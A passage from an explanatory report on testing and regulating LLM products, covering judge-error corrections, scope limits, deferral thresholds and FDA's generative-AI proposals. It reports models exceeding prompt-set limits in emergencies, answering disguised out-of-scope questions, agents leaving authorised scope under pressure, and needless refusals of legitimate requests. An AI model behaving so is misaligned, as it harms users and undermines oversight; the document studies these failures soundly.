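If the true failure rate were exactly at the tolerance *a*, the judge would be expected to flag this share of outputs:

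*a*′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *a*

The tester compares the judge's flags with *a*′ instead of *a*, after lowering it to allow for chance. With *N* judged outputs, *n*₁ human-labelled failures, *n*₀ human-labelled non-failures and a 5% limit on type I errors, the service passes if the judge flags a smaller share than

*a*′ − 1.645 × √[*a*′(1 − *a*′)/*N* + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁ + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*₀]

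Suppose the billing company tolerates a 2.5% failure rate, and its judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.03. The company has 50 labelled failures, 500 labelled non-failures and 10,000 judged conversations.

1. The shifted threshold is 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.025 = 5.18%.
2. The three terms under the square root are 4.9, 1.1 and 55.3 millionths. They add up to 61.4 millionths, whose square root is 0.78 percentage points.
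3. The allowance for chance is 1.645 × 0.78 = 1.29 points, so the corrected threshold is 3.89%.
4. The judge flags 3.89% on average when the true failure rate is (3.89% − 3%)/0.87 = 1.02%. A service needs a rate that low to have an even chance of passing.

At that failure rate, the judge would flag about 389 of the 10,000 conversations, and about three-quarters of those flags would be false alarms.

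About 90% of the uncertainty comes from the third term, the estimate of the false positive rate from only 500 sound conversations. Having people label more conversations therefore reduces the uncertainty much more than having the judge grade more of them.

| Change to the example | Corrected threshold | True failure rate with an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 judged conversations instead of 10,000 | 3.93% | 1.1% |
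| 5,000 labelled non-failures instead of 500 | 4.62% | 1.9% |
| Judge's error rates known exactly | 4.81% | 2.1% |

In this example, the company would do better without the judge. If people graded 550 random conversations and the test allowed up to seven failures, a service with a true failure rate of 1.4% would have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge beats direct human grading, and these numbers do not meet it. To meet it at a true failure rate of 1%, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 would need an FPR below about 0.24%, however many conversations it graded.

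Judges are more useful when failures are common. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a tolerance of 25%, ten times the billing company's, and false positives matter less at that level. On real data, including toxic comments and the safety of chatbot replies, they found that a good judge often gave a more powerful test than human grading alone. Their guarantee against type I errors relies on a normal approximation, which they acknowledge may be less accurate when failures are rare.

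The 50 labelled failures are also hard to find. At a failure rate of 1%, people would have to grade about 5,000 random conversations to collect them, and those grades would already test the claim directly. The company would probably use failures from older versions instead, or from tests designed to provoke failures. A judge that catches 90% of those may not catch 90% of the new version's failures.

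### Combining human and LLM grades

A tester can use the same two error rates to correct the estimated failure rate instead of the threshold. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on medical screening, is

true failure rate ≈ (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs but wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false positive rate of 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the judge marked less than 3.2% of pairs as similar. With only 94 dissimilar pairs tested, the judge's real false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, which is too uncertain to support a failure limit of 2.5%.

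Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes a different route. People grade a random sample of the outputs, the judge grades both that sample and a much larger one, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error:

estimate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate − human rate) on the small sample

Suppose the judge flags 4.6% of 10,000 conversations as failures. In a separate random sample of 1,000, it flags 45 and people find 18 failures, so it overstates the failure rate by 2.7 percentage points. The prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is 4.6% − 2.7% = 1.9%.

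PPI works even if the judge is more accurate on some kinds of conversation than others, because a random sample contains easy and hard kinds in roughly the right proportions. This depends on the sample being random, so a tester cannot use 50 hand-picked failures in the formula.

Plain PPI can still be less precise than human grades alone, because a poor judge adds noise. A version called PPI++ weights the judge's contribution to minimise the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods. The table applies these formulas to the judge in the billing example, with a true failure rate of 1.8%, 1,000 randomly chosen conversations graded by humans, and 10,000 more graded only by the judge.

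| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human grades only | 0.42 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.68 |
| PPI | 0.59 |
| PPI++ | 0.36 |

PPI++ is the only method that improves on using human grades alone. Its best weight for the judge here is about 0.32, and the 10,000 judged conversations are worth only roughly 390 extra human grades. That is still a real saving if a clinician has to do the grading.

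*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found a gain of similar size on a benchmark called R-Judge, where the judge's average was off by about 13 percentage points. The judge alone gave the narrowest confidence interval, but that interval was invalid because it was centred on the wrong value. Three methods that combined the judge with human labels avoided this error and gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than human labels alone. Getting the same improvement without the judge would have required about 40% to 55% more human labels.

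Feng and colleagues also found that PPI methods usually gave a more powerful test than their own. They prefer to measure TPR and FPR separately because those rates show a developer whether a judge misses failures or raises false alarms. A company could use those rates to choose a judge and PPI++ to test the claim, with separate human-labelled data for each step. Choosing the judge that does best on the test data raises the chance of accepting a bad product.

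### Errors that judge and model share

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. If both have learned an outdated rule about late fees, the model will state the rule confidently and the judge will mark it correct. Garcia and colleagues warn that judges can give higher scores to answers from their own model, longer answers, and answers in a particular position. Using another company's model as the judge may reduce the bias toward a model's own answers, but not necessarily the shared mistakes.

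The correction for TPR and FPR can fail when the judge and the model share errors. Suppose the billing judge caught 90% of the labelled failures, which came from an older model, but catches only half of the new model's failures because it shares that model's misunderstandings. A service with a true failure rate of 2.5% would then pass roughly one time in three, instead of at most one time in twenty. Having the judge grade more conversations would not reveal the problem.

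People can audit the judge by regrading a sample of its work, but to find failures it missed, they have to include conversations that it passed. Many companies would naturally look at the flagged conversations, which show only how many flags are false alarms. FDA's 2022 guidance describes a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when a study includes only the cases that someone has checked against the reference standard.

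If people regrade 500 randomly chosen conversations that the judge passed and find no failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate among all the conversations it passed is about 0.6%. That uses up almost a quarter of a 2.5% tolerance. The company could also plant known errors in good conversations to test whether the judge catches them, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes naturally.

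An audit of a judge may soon be out of date because the supplier updates the judge or the product starts to fail in new ways, so Garcia and colleagues recommend rechecking judges periodically. They conclude that current evidence supports using judges alongside human evaluators for safety-critical products, not instead of them. Overall agreement with clinicians is a weak reason to trust a judge. If 2% of answers are dangerous, a judge that approves every answer agrees with a perfect clinician 98% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones.

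Human auditors also miss errors. A doctor who reads only the finished note cannot tell that it omits an allergy the patient mentioned, and even a doctor with the transcript may accept a plausible but incorrect drug dose without looking it up. To find some of the errors that auditors miss, the company needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the pharmacy's record of the dose or the fee that the customer eventually paid.

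## Restricting what the system may be used for

Graders can judge only the conversations that a tester collects, so a test of billing disputes supports no claim about mortgage advice. Device makers deal with untested uses by stating which patients, users and settings the evidence covers and excluding the rest from the claim. An exclusion protects people only if something prevents the excluded use, which is hard when the product will answer any question.

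### How labels narrow a claim

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, contains most of the usual restrictions. An indication names the condition and the patients a device is for, and a contraindication names patients who should not use it.

| Restriction | In UpDoc's case | Who or what enforces it |
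|---|---|---|
| Indication | Adults with type 2 diabetes | The prescribing clinician |
| Contraindication | People with type 1 diabetes | The prescribing clinician |
| Prescription-only status | No access without a prescription | The prescribing clinician |
| User group | Trained clinicians set the treatment plan, and patients follow it | Separate interfaces for the two groups |
| Warning | Seek medical attention for symptoms that the plan does not cover | The software, which locks |

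The clinician applies the first three restrictions before the patient opens the app, so these restrictions can control who uses a product but not what they ask it. A patient who asks a diabetes chatbot about chest pain is using it off-label (for a purpose its maker did not state), perhaps without noticing.

European law requires makers to describe both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, imagine a model that helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. Its maker has limited it to patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. A doctor then asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and the model answers. The maker has changed nothing, but the product now has a use that nobody assessed. Onitiu and colleagues conclude that makers should start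 from how people could use a model and work back to a statement of intended use.

### Limits written into the prompt

The easiest way to restrict a language model is to state in the system prompt what it must not do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), tested whether this works. Under FDA guidance, decision-support software can avoid being classed as a medical device if it gives clinicians general information that they can review for themselves. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction in an emergency counts as a device.

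The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to stay on the non-device side of that line. In each of five clinical settings, they first asked about preventive care, then described an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each scenario five times per model, then repeated the experiment with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from FDA's guidance. The table shows how often the models' final answers were device-like.

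| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 answers across five scenarios, so the differences between the two models are uncertain, and both models date from 2024. But the main finding does not depend on precise rates, because an instruction that fails in half of emergencies does not work as a restriction. The 48 examples did not help in emergencies, and the models usually broke the rule before anyone pleaded with them.

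Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their table of examples seems to contradict this. In it, Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. Much of the other advice was sound, such as giving naloxone for the overdose, and a real patient might have died if the model had refused to answer. A maker who excludes emergencies therefore still has to decide how the product should respond to one, and test that response as part of the claim.

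Newer models also break explicit instructions. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 171 questions from patients who needed help with a task. It reports that instructions not to guess at the patient's situation, and not to move on before a step was complete, reduced errors. The models still erred on 47.5% of questions on average, and the best combination of model and context erred on 28.1%.

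### Limits built into the software

A maker can instead put the restriction in ordinary code, outside the model. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a decision-support system for clinics with few resources that screens each message before the model receives it. The screen blocks five kinds of request, including those about children's doses and sedatives. It blocks a message only when it detects both a request and a hazardous subject. Screening for the subject alone would also block a clinician who recorded that a patient had received an antibiotic.

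The screen made no errors on 21 test messages, blocking nine and passing twelve. With so few messages, it could miss up to 28% of requests it should block and wrongly block up to 22% of legitimate ones, at 95% confidence for each. Code of this kind gives the same result every time and is unaffected by a change of model, but it can consistently misclassify a phrase that its programmers did not foresee. Testers can measure how often a prompt fails, as Weissman and colleagues did, so the designers go too far when they argue that no one can give a regulator evidence for a refusal that depends on a prompt.

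### UpDoc

The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 (submission K253281; FDA, 2025). A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by keypad, chat or voice. A conversational agent collects this information, and the software computes the next insulin instruction from the clinician's settings.

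The agent therefore cannot choose a dose, even though it can talk freely. As a similar safeguard, if the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

Both safeguards still depend on the agent recording what the patient meant. Suppose a patient with a target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL says "one-fifteen" but the agent records 150. The dosing rules will then correctly calculate a dose from the wrong reading. By default, no adjustment may exceed 20%, so one such error could raise a 30-unit dose by at most 6 units. If a patient says "I've been a bit wobbly" and the agent does not record a symptom, nothing triggers the lock. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies the model's possible failure to "extract and route the right facts" as the main risk if the dosing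 rules are fixed.

FDA's decision summary marks clinical studies "not applicable," and the company states in its own summary that it did no clinical testing. FDA cleared the app by comparing it with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with the same intended use. The evidence consisted of software and cybersecurity testing and studies of whether patients and clinicians could perform the critical tasks safely. FDA found the participants representative of the intended users, but the summary does not state how many there were or how often they made mistakes.

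The comparison with d-Nav is most convincing for the dosing function that the two products share. It is weaker for the conversational agent, because d-Nav's patients enter their data by keypad. The public record does not give the rate at which the agent misrecords readings or misses symptoms. Innolitics, which sells advice on winning clearance, points out that the record also does not identify the language model, its version, the prompts, the sampling settings or how the company tested them. FDA may have seen all of this in confidence, but a hospital cannot tell from the published documents which configuration the evidence covers. Innolitics also mentions an earlier Stanford trial of a voice-based insulin assistant, but FDA's summary does not rely on it.

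#### UpDoc's change plan

FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes that the company may later make without a new submission. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, the same number as the company's summary:

- default values and clinical definitions, such as the maximum dose a clinician can set
- references to insulin products
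- additional dosing features, such as sliding scales
- the user interface, including new languages
- new ways to enter existing data, including voice commands

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The updated software must pass all its automated tests, and data imported from a new source must exactly match manually entered values.

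These criteria suit a dose calculator better than a conversational agent. An agent that misrecords one reading in a hundred still has a 61% chance of a perfect score on 50 test conversations.

The plan classifies support for Spanish or Mandarin as an interface change. In a keypad app, that might mean little more than translating the labels, but an agent that listens to patients would have to understand a whole new set of wordings, and English test results are weak evidence of how well it will do so. The published categories do not mention replacing the language model. FDA requires a new submission for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the company makes the first assessment of whether a change could have that effect.

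#### Is UpDoc a generative device?

UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance in June. The company describes the app as the first medical-device software to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Another law firm, Steptoe, accepts that description in its newsletter *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* but stresses that the clearance is narrow and the dosing algorithm is locked.

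The US government gives a different account. After FDA published its discussion paper in August 2026, health department spokesperson Grace Davis Jamison told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet with generative AI. FDA's decision summary for UpDoc refers to a "Conversation Service" and does not mention a language model.

Both accounts could be true if FDA regards the dose calculator as the device and the conversation as a way of entering data. The version FDA reviewed may also differ from the one the company announced, and Innolitics was unsure in June whether they were the same. If UpDoc is a generative device, the next applicant has a precedent for getting one that talks to patients cleared without a clinical study. Otherwise, FDA has yet to show publicly what evidence it would want about the conversation.

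### Prof. Valmed

Prof. Valmed, a European product that helps medical professionals with diagnosis and treatment, restricts where its answers come from. In April 2025 it became the first AI tool for clinical decision support with EU class IIb certification, according to VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025). VDE is a German technology association that helped develop the product. Class IIb covers medium- to high-risk devices such as ventilators, which an independent testing organisation must assess before sale, according to heise's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

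When a doctor asks a question, the software searches a database of validated medical sources. The language model writes an answer, with references, from the search results.

| | UpDoc | Prof. Valmed |
|---|---|---|
| Who converses with it | Patients | Medical professionals |
| Main restriction | Fixed rules compute the dose | Answers draw on a curated set of sources |
| Error that can remain | The agent records the wrong data | The model misreads a sound source or applies it to the wrong patient |
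| Who might catch it | A clinician reviewing the patient's records | The doctor, by checking the references |

UpDoc's restriction is tighter than Prof. Valmed's, because a fixed rule can guarantee that a dose follows from its inputs, whereas a model can summarise even a good library incorrectly. But UpDoc's approach works only for jobs that can be reduced to rules. No formula produces a differential diagnosis, so Prof. Valmed must depend more on its users. VDE reports rigorous testing but gives no failure rate. A doctor who trusts the product may also stop opening the references.

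### The MHRA workshop

Some makers avoid these questions by stating that their product has no medical purpose. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) discussed when that claim stops being credible at a workshop on 5 February 2026. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' opinions and is explicitly not an MHRA policy position.

The workshop considered two products. TORTUS listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Its maker, whose researchers counted errors in GPT-4's clinical notes, has declared it a class I device, the lowest-risk class. Delegates tried to identify the point at which documentation becomes help with a clinical decision. Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers an AI health coach called Nu as a wellness tool and wants it to explain customers' blood tests. Delegates thought that interpreting their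 results could bring Nu close to being a medical device.

They identified words in a statement of purpose that tend to imply a medical use, such as the verbs "diagnose", "assess", "screen" and "prescribe" and the nouns "disease" and "disorder". Context matters too, since advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but delegates thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

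The product's own wording also affects whether it is a medical device. Delegates thought "You have this disease" would probably make it one, but did not think "You may have this disease" would. This distinction is hard to apply to a model that samples its words. If the model writes "may" in 95% of such answers and omits it in the rest, a regulator who reads one transcript could reach either conclusion.

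Delegates considered disclaimers such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient. They thought a product's classification as a device should depend on its actual functions and risks, whatever its maker's stated intent. A disclaimer also relies on users to notice when an answer has gone beyond the tested scope, and delegates doubted that lay users could. They preferred technical guardrails, such as limiting replies to predefined uses or switching off diagnostic output in a non-clinical tool.

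However, strong guardrails can drive users away. General-purpose chatbots may not have them, so a patient who gets a refusal from a regulated product can ask an unregulated one the same question. Suppose a product refuses 1,000 questions in a month, users take 400 of them to a general chatbot, and it gives dangerous advice 5% of the time. The regulated product's failure rate will not include those 20 dangerous answers. Delegates recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, which would prevent such answers but also remove a source of help that many people already use.

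A different weakness in human safeguards came up in the TORTUS discussion. Clinicians are supposed to check each note, but they may check less carefully as the notes improve. A restriction that relies on human checking can therefore become less effective as the product gets better.

### Testing whether a product keeps to its scope

A maker can turn a restriction such as "this product only answers questions about diabetes medicines" into a performance claim. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing explicitly for out-of-scope advice, which may breach regulations even when it is correct. Needless refusals also matter, as needless referrals did for the billing service. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026), a study of a model that works with brain-recording equipment, counts it as a failure when the model rejects a feasible request as unsupported.

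The claim needs a separate limit for each error. Suppose the diabetes product receives 10,000 questions, of which 500 are out of scope.

| Setting | Out-of-scope questions answered | In-scope questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive: answers 5% of out-of-scope questions, refuses 1% of in-scope ones | 25 | 95 |
| Strict: answers 1% of out-of-scope questions, refuses 10% of in-scope ones | 5 | 950 |

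The strict setting prevents 20 out-of-scope answers but causes 855 more needless refusals. Whether it is the better setting depends on what those 20 answers would have been about.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured both errors. They gave each model the system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments or answering bank customers. They tested each assistant with 50 in-scope questions and 3,351 exam questions from unrelated subjects, in English and two other languages. They also had a model disguise the exam questions as requests the assistant might normally receive. The table shows some of the English results.

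| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a reminder | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B), with a reminder | 98.3% | 98.4% | 85.4% |

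The reminder was an instruction, placed after the user's message, to forget that message and focus on the system prompt. It made Flash-Lite refuse over 40% of legitimate questions but had almost no such effect on Llama-3.3, so a maker has to measure the trade-off for its own configuration.

Lei and colleagues also combine the two rates into one score, which hides the trade-off between them. GPT-4o mini, which refuses a third of its proper users, and Flash-Lite without the reminder, which answers most disguised questions, get similar scores of 77 and 80.

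Scope restrictions can also weaken during a conversation. Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, refused 99.6% of undisguised out-of-scope questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one. A test that starts a new session for each question would miss this drop.

These tests leave out the hardest cases. An exam question about physics is plainly outside a medical scheduler's job, and the researchers kept an in-scope question only if all three annotators agreed that it belonged. A diabetes assistant is more likely to be asked "Could my tablets be making my chest hurt?", and experts may disagree about whether that question is in scope. The maker has to decide such cases in the written scope before testing, or graders will judge them differently.

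All these models are now old, but newer ones still vary. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested eight models as agents under pressure to finish a task and found that they stayed within their authorised scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. The tasks were not medical, so the figures do not predict how a health product would behave, but they show that a buyer cannot assume a capable recent model will stay within its authorised scope.

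As with any failure rate, supporting a limit of 1% on out-of-scope answers takes at least 299 out-of-scope questions. If only 5% of real questions are out of scope, testers would have to collect about 6,000 real questions to find 299. Most will write their own out-of-scope questions instead, and must then justify the mix of questions they chose.

### Handing uncertain cases to people

A product can also decline a question that is within its scope but that it will probably get wrong, which is called deferral. For example, the billing service could give each draft answer a confidence score from 0 to 1 and send the conversation to staff if the score is below a threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer failures reach customers but gives staff more work.

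Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the threshold, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced for a wide range of prediction problems. For the billing service it works like this:

1. Collect *n* graded conversations. At each possible threshold, count a loss of 1 if the service would have answered and failed severely, and 0 if it would have answered acceptably or deferred.
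2. Calculate the observed risk at each threshold, which is the average loss over all *n* conversations.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × observed risk + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ tolerance

With 500 conversations and a tolerance of 2.5%, the observed risk can be at most (501 × 0.025 − 1)/500, or about 2.3%, which allows at most 11 failures.

The extra 1/(*n* + 1) comes from counting the next conversation as a failure. If the company knew the outcomes of all 501 conversations, including the next one, it could choose the lowest threshold with an average loss of 2.5% or less. The next conversation is equally likely to be any of the 501, so its expected loss would also be 2.5% or less. Because the company does not know the next outcome, it assumes a failure. This assumption cannot lower the threshold, so it cannot increase the expected loss.

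The table gives hypothetical results for four thresholds.

| Threshold | Conversations answered | Severe failures | Left side of the formula | Failure rate among answered conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 24 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 430 | 16 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| 0.7 | 350 | 11 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Of these thresholds, the company would choose 0.7 and defer 150 conversations.

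#### The assumptions

The guarantee requires the graded conversations and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. They are exchangeable if all are drawn at random from the same users, with the same version of the service. The grades must also be correct, the loss must have a known maximum (here 1), and deferring everything must bring the loss within the tolerance.

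The loss must also never increase as the threshold rises. This holds only if deferral counts as harmless, which would be wrong for a suicidal patient who has to wait until morning for a reply. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if raising the threshold can increase the loss, the actual risk can exceed the tolerance by almost any amount up to the maximum loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to some losses of this kind if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that one extra case hardly changes its result.

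#### What an average leaves out

A customer who receives an answer cares about the failure rate among answers. The formula counts the 150 deferred conversations as successes, so it understates that rate, which in the table is 3.1% at the chosen threshold, above the 2.5% tolerance. The gap can be much larger. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) applied the method to a system that predicts changes of emotion in dialogue. On one dataset, the average risk was 8% to 14% overall but 51% to 57% in dialogues where the system made at least one prediction.

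*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is also an average over the sets of graded conversations that the company might have drawn. The company draws only one set, which may happen to contain unusually few failures. Even if the company had fixed the threshold in advance, 11 failures in 500 would give a 95% upper bound of about 3.6% on the failure rate. An acceptance test for a rate below 2.5% at the same confidence level would allow only six failures. Conformal risk control is therefore a reasonable way to set a threshold, but the company should test the resulting service on new conversations before claiming a rate below 2.5%.

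Averages can also hide errors in rare, severe cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) set a separate limit on these errors for several medical-image datasets. To support a 1% limit on its COVID-19 data, the study would have needed at least 459 severe cases without an error, even for a single candidate policy, but it had only 366.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a stricter guarantee, that the failure rate among answered cases is within the tolerance with a stated probability. If the service fails on a share *μ* of all cases and the tolerance is *α*, it must defer at least

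(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of them. For a 4.8% failure rate and a 2.5% tolerance, that is 2.4%, or 12 of the 500 conversations. Only a perfect confidence score would achieve this, by picking out 12 of the 24 failures and nothing else. The score in the table deferred 150 conversations and still left too many failures among the rest.

In practice, confidence scores can be unreliable. The small and medium-sized open models that Kotte tested reported average confidence of 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task. A maker should therefore publish both the product's failure rate and the share of cases it answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses these two quantities to describe a deferral policy. Without both, a buyer cannot tell a reliable product from one that passes most of its work to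 staff.

A threshold is also reliable only for cases like those used to set it. When Kotte applied fixed thresholds to new datasets on which the models' error rates exceeded the target, the error rate among the answers let through was still above the target in 14 of 16 trials. A company that changes its model or gains a new kind of customer has to grade new conversations and set the threshold again.

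## Testing general competence instead of individual cases

A deferral threshold, like an acceptance test, is reliable only for conversations similar to those the maker has already graded. In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, FDA considers having evaluators test a device's skills, somewhat as examiners test a trainee doctor's, rather than try to sample everything patients might ask. Evaluators would then infer from the results how the device will handle untested cases.

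The paper is a request for comment, not policy. FDA states that the paper does not set out even proposed expectations for the evidence makers should submit, and that it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and *GenAI*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, counts more than 500 comments. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that in early November FDA was still only planning to develop a policy. Developing one may take a long time. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and key guidance only years later.

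### Two axes of risk

FDA would rate each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, which ranges from giving information, to telling the user what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) relays some of FDA's examples.

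| What the function does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the user | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to change an insulin dose |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice count as less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction, so FDA would look at whole, realistic conversations. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA may treat functions for patients as riskier than those for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

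Lenz compares the two axes to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a device becomes more independent, fewer people can stop an error before it injures someone, so harm becomes more likely. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the device is wrong, which neither axis measures. A chatbot that gives bad advice about chest pain in one conversation in 10 has the same place on the grid as one that does so in one in 10,000. The grid can help FDA decide how much evidence to ask for, but not whether the results are good enough. Covington notes that FDA has not yet described the evidence it would want for each region, or how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III.

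### The ten skills

In FDA's scheme, the first stage of testing is benchmarking, which means running a device through many standard tests without patients. Evaluators would test the deployed configuration, not just the foundation model, because prompts, retrieval, guardrails and the user interface can all change how a device performs, as the law firm WSGR explains. FDA lists ten elements, and evaluators would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

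| Group | Element | Examples of what evaluators would test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates as symptoms develop, and whether it escalates too often |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without needless refusals |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
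| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, users' excessive trust |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs, long conversations |
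| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Dialects, accents, literacy, demographic groups |
| Agents only | Planning and using tools | Noticing a tool's errors, asking a person before an irreversible step |

The list covers much that a medical knowledge test leaves out. For example, a multiple-choice question already contains the relevant facts, so it cannot test whether a device would ask about the patient's other medicines.

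Evaluators would fix their methods and pass marks beforehand. Graders would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the foundation model's developer, and these conditions "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". If a maker builds its device on an OpenAI model, for example, neither the maker nor OpenAI could supply the judge. Innolitics adds that makers must validate an LLM judge against human grades, which is sound advice but goes beyond the FDA sentence it quotes.

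FDA also recognises that a public benchmark's questions may be in a model's training data and may not represent the patients who will use the device, and that the best models may all score near the maximum. According to WSGR, FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could keep test sets secret and run parts of the assessment. A shared secret test would let hospitals compare products, which they cannot do when each maker writes its own. The organisation running it would need a steady supply of new questions, because makers who see their scores can tune the next version of their product to the test.

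### Five ways to confirm performance in use

FDA accepts that benchmarking may not show how a device performs in clinical use, and lists five ways to find out. These are progressively more rigorous and expose patients more to the device. The last column gives their limits for a conversational product.

| Method | What happens | Limit for a conversational product |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes inputs that real patients supplied earlier | Later messages respond to someone else's replies |
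| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but nobody acts on its output | The patient never answers the device |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors present set cases | Actors may describe symptoms more clearly than patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Independent clinicians judge real cases and the device's outputs | Someone still has to hold the conversations |
| Prospective study | People use the device under a plan fixed beforehand | It costs more and exposes people to errors |

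Giese (2026) argues in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that the first two methods do not work for interactive devices. These methods can still test a device's first reply, which matters when a patient opens by describing a stroke. Giese expects that interactive devices will often need prospective studies with hundreds of participants, although the FDA has said that not every device would need one.

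FDA has not settled the comparator either. It suggests a panel of clinicians or a median clinician, and Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not decided whether these should be generalists or specialists. FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would get without them, which may be none. The choice can decide whether a product passes. Suppose a night-time chatbot gives safe advice in 90% of cases, a doctor would do so in 97%, and people without care make a safe choice in 70%. The chatbot does worse than the doctor but much better than no care, which may be the realistic alternative at night.

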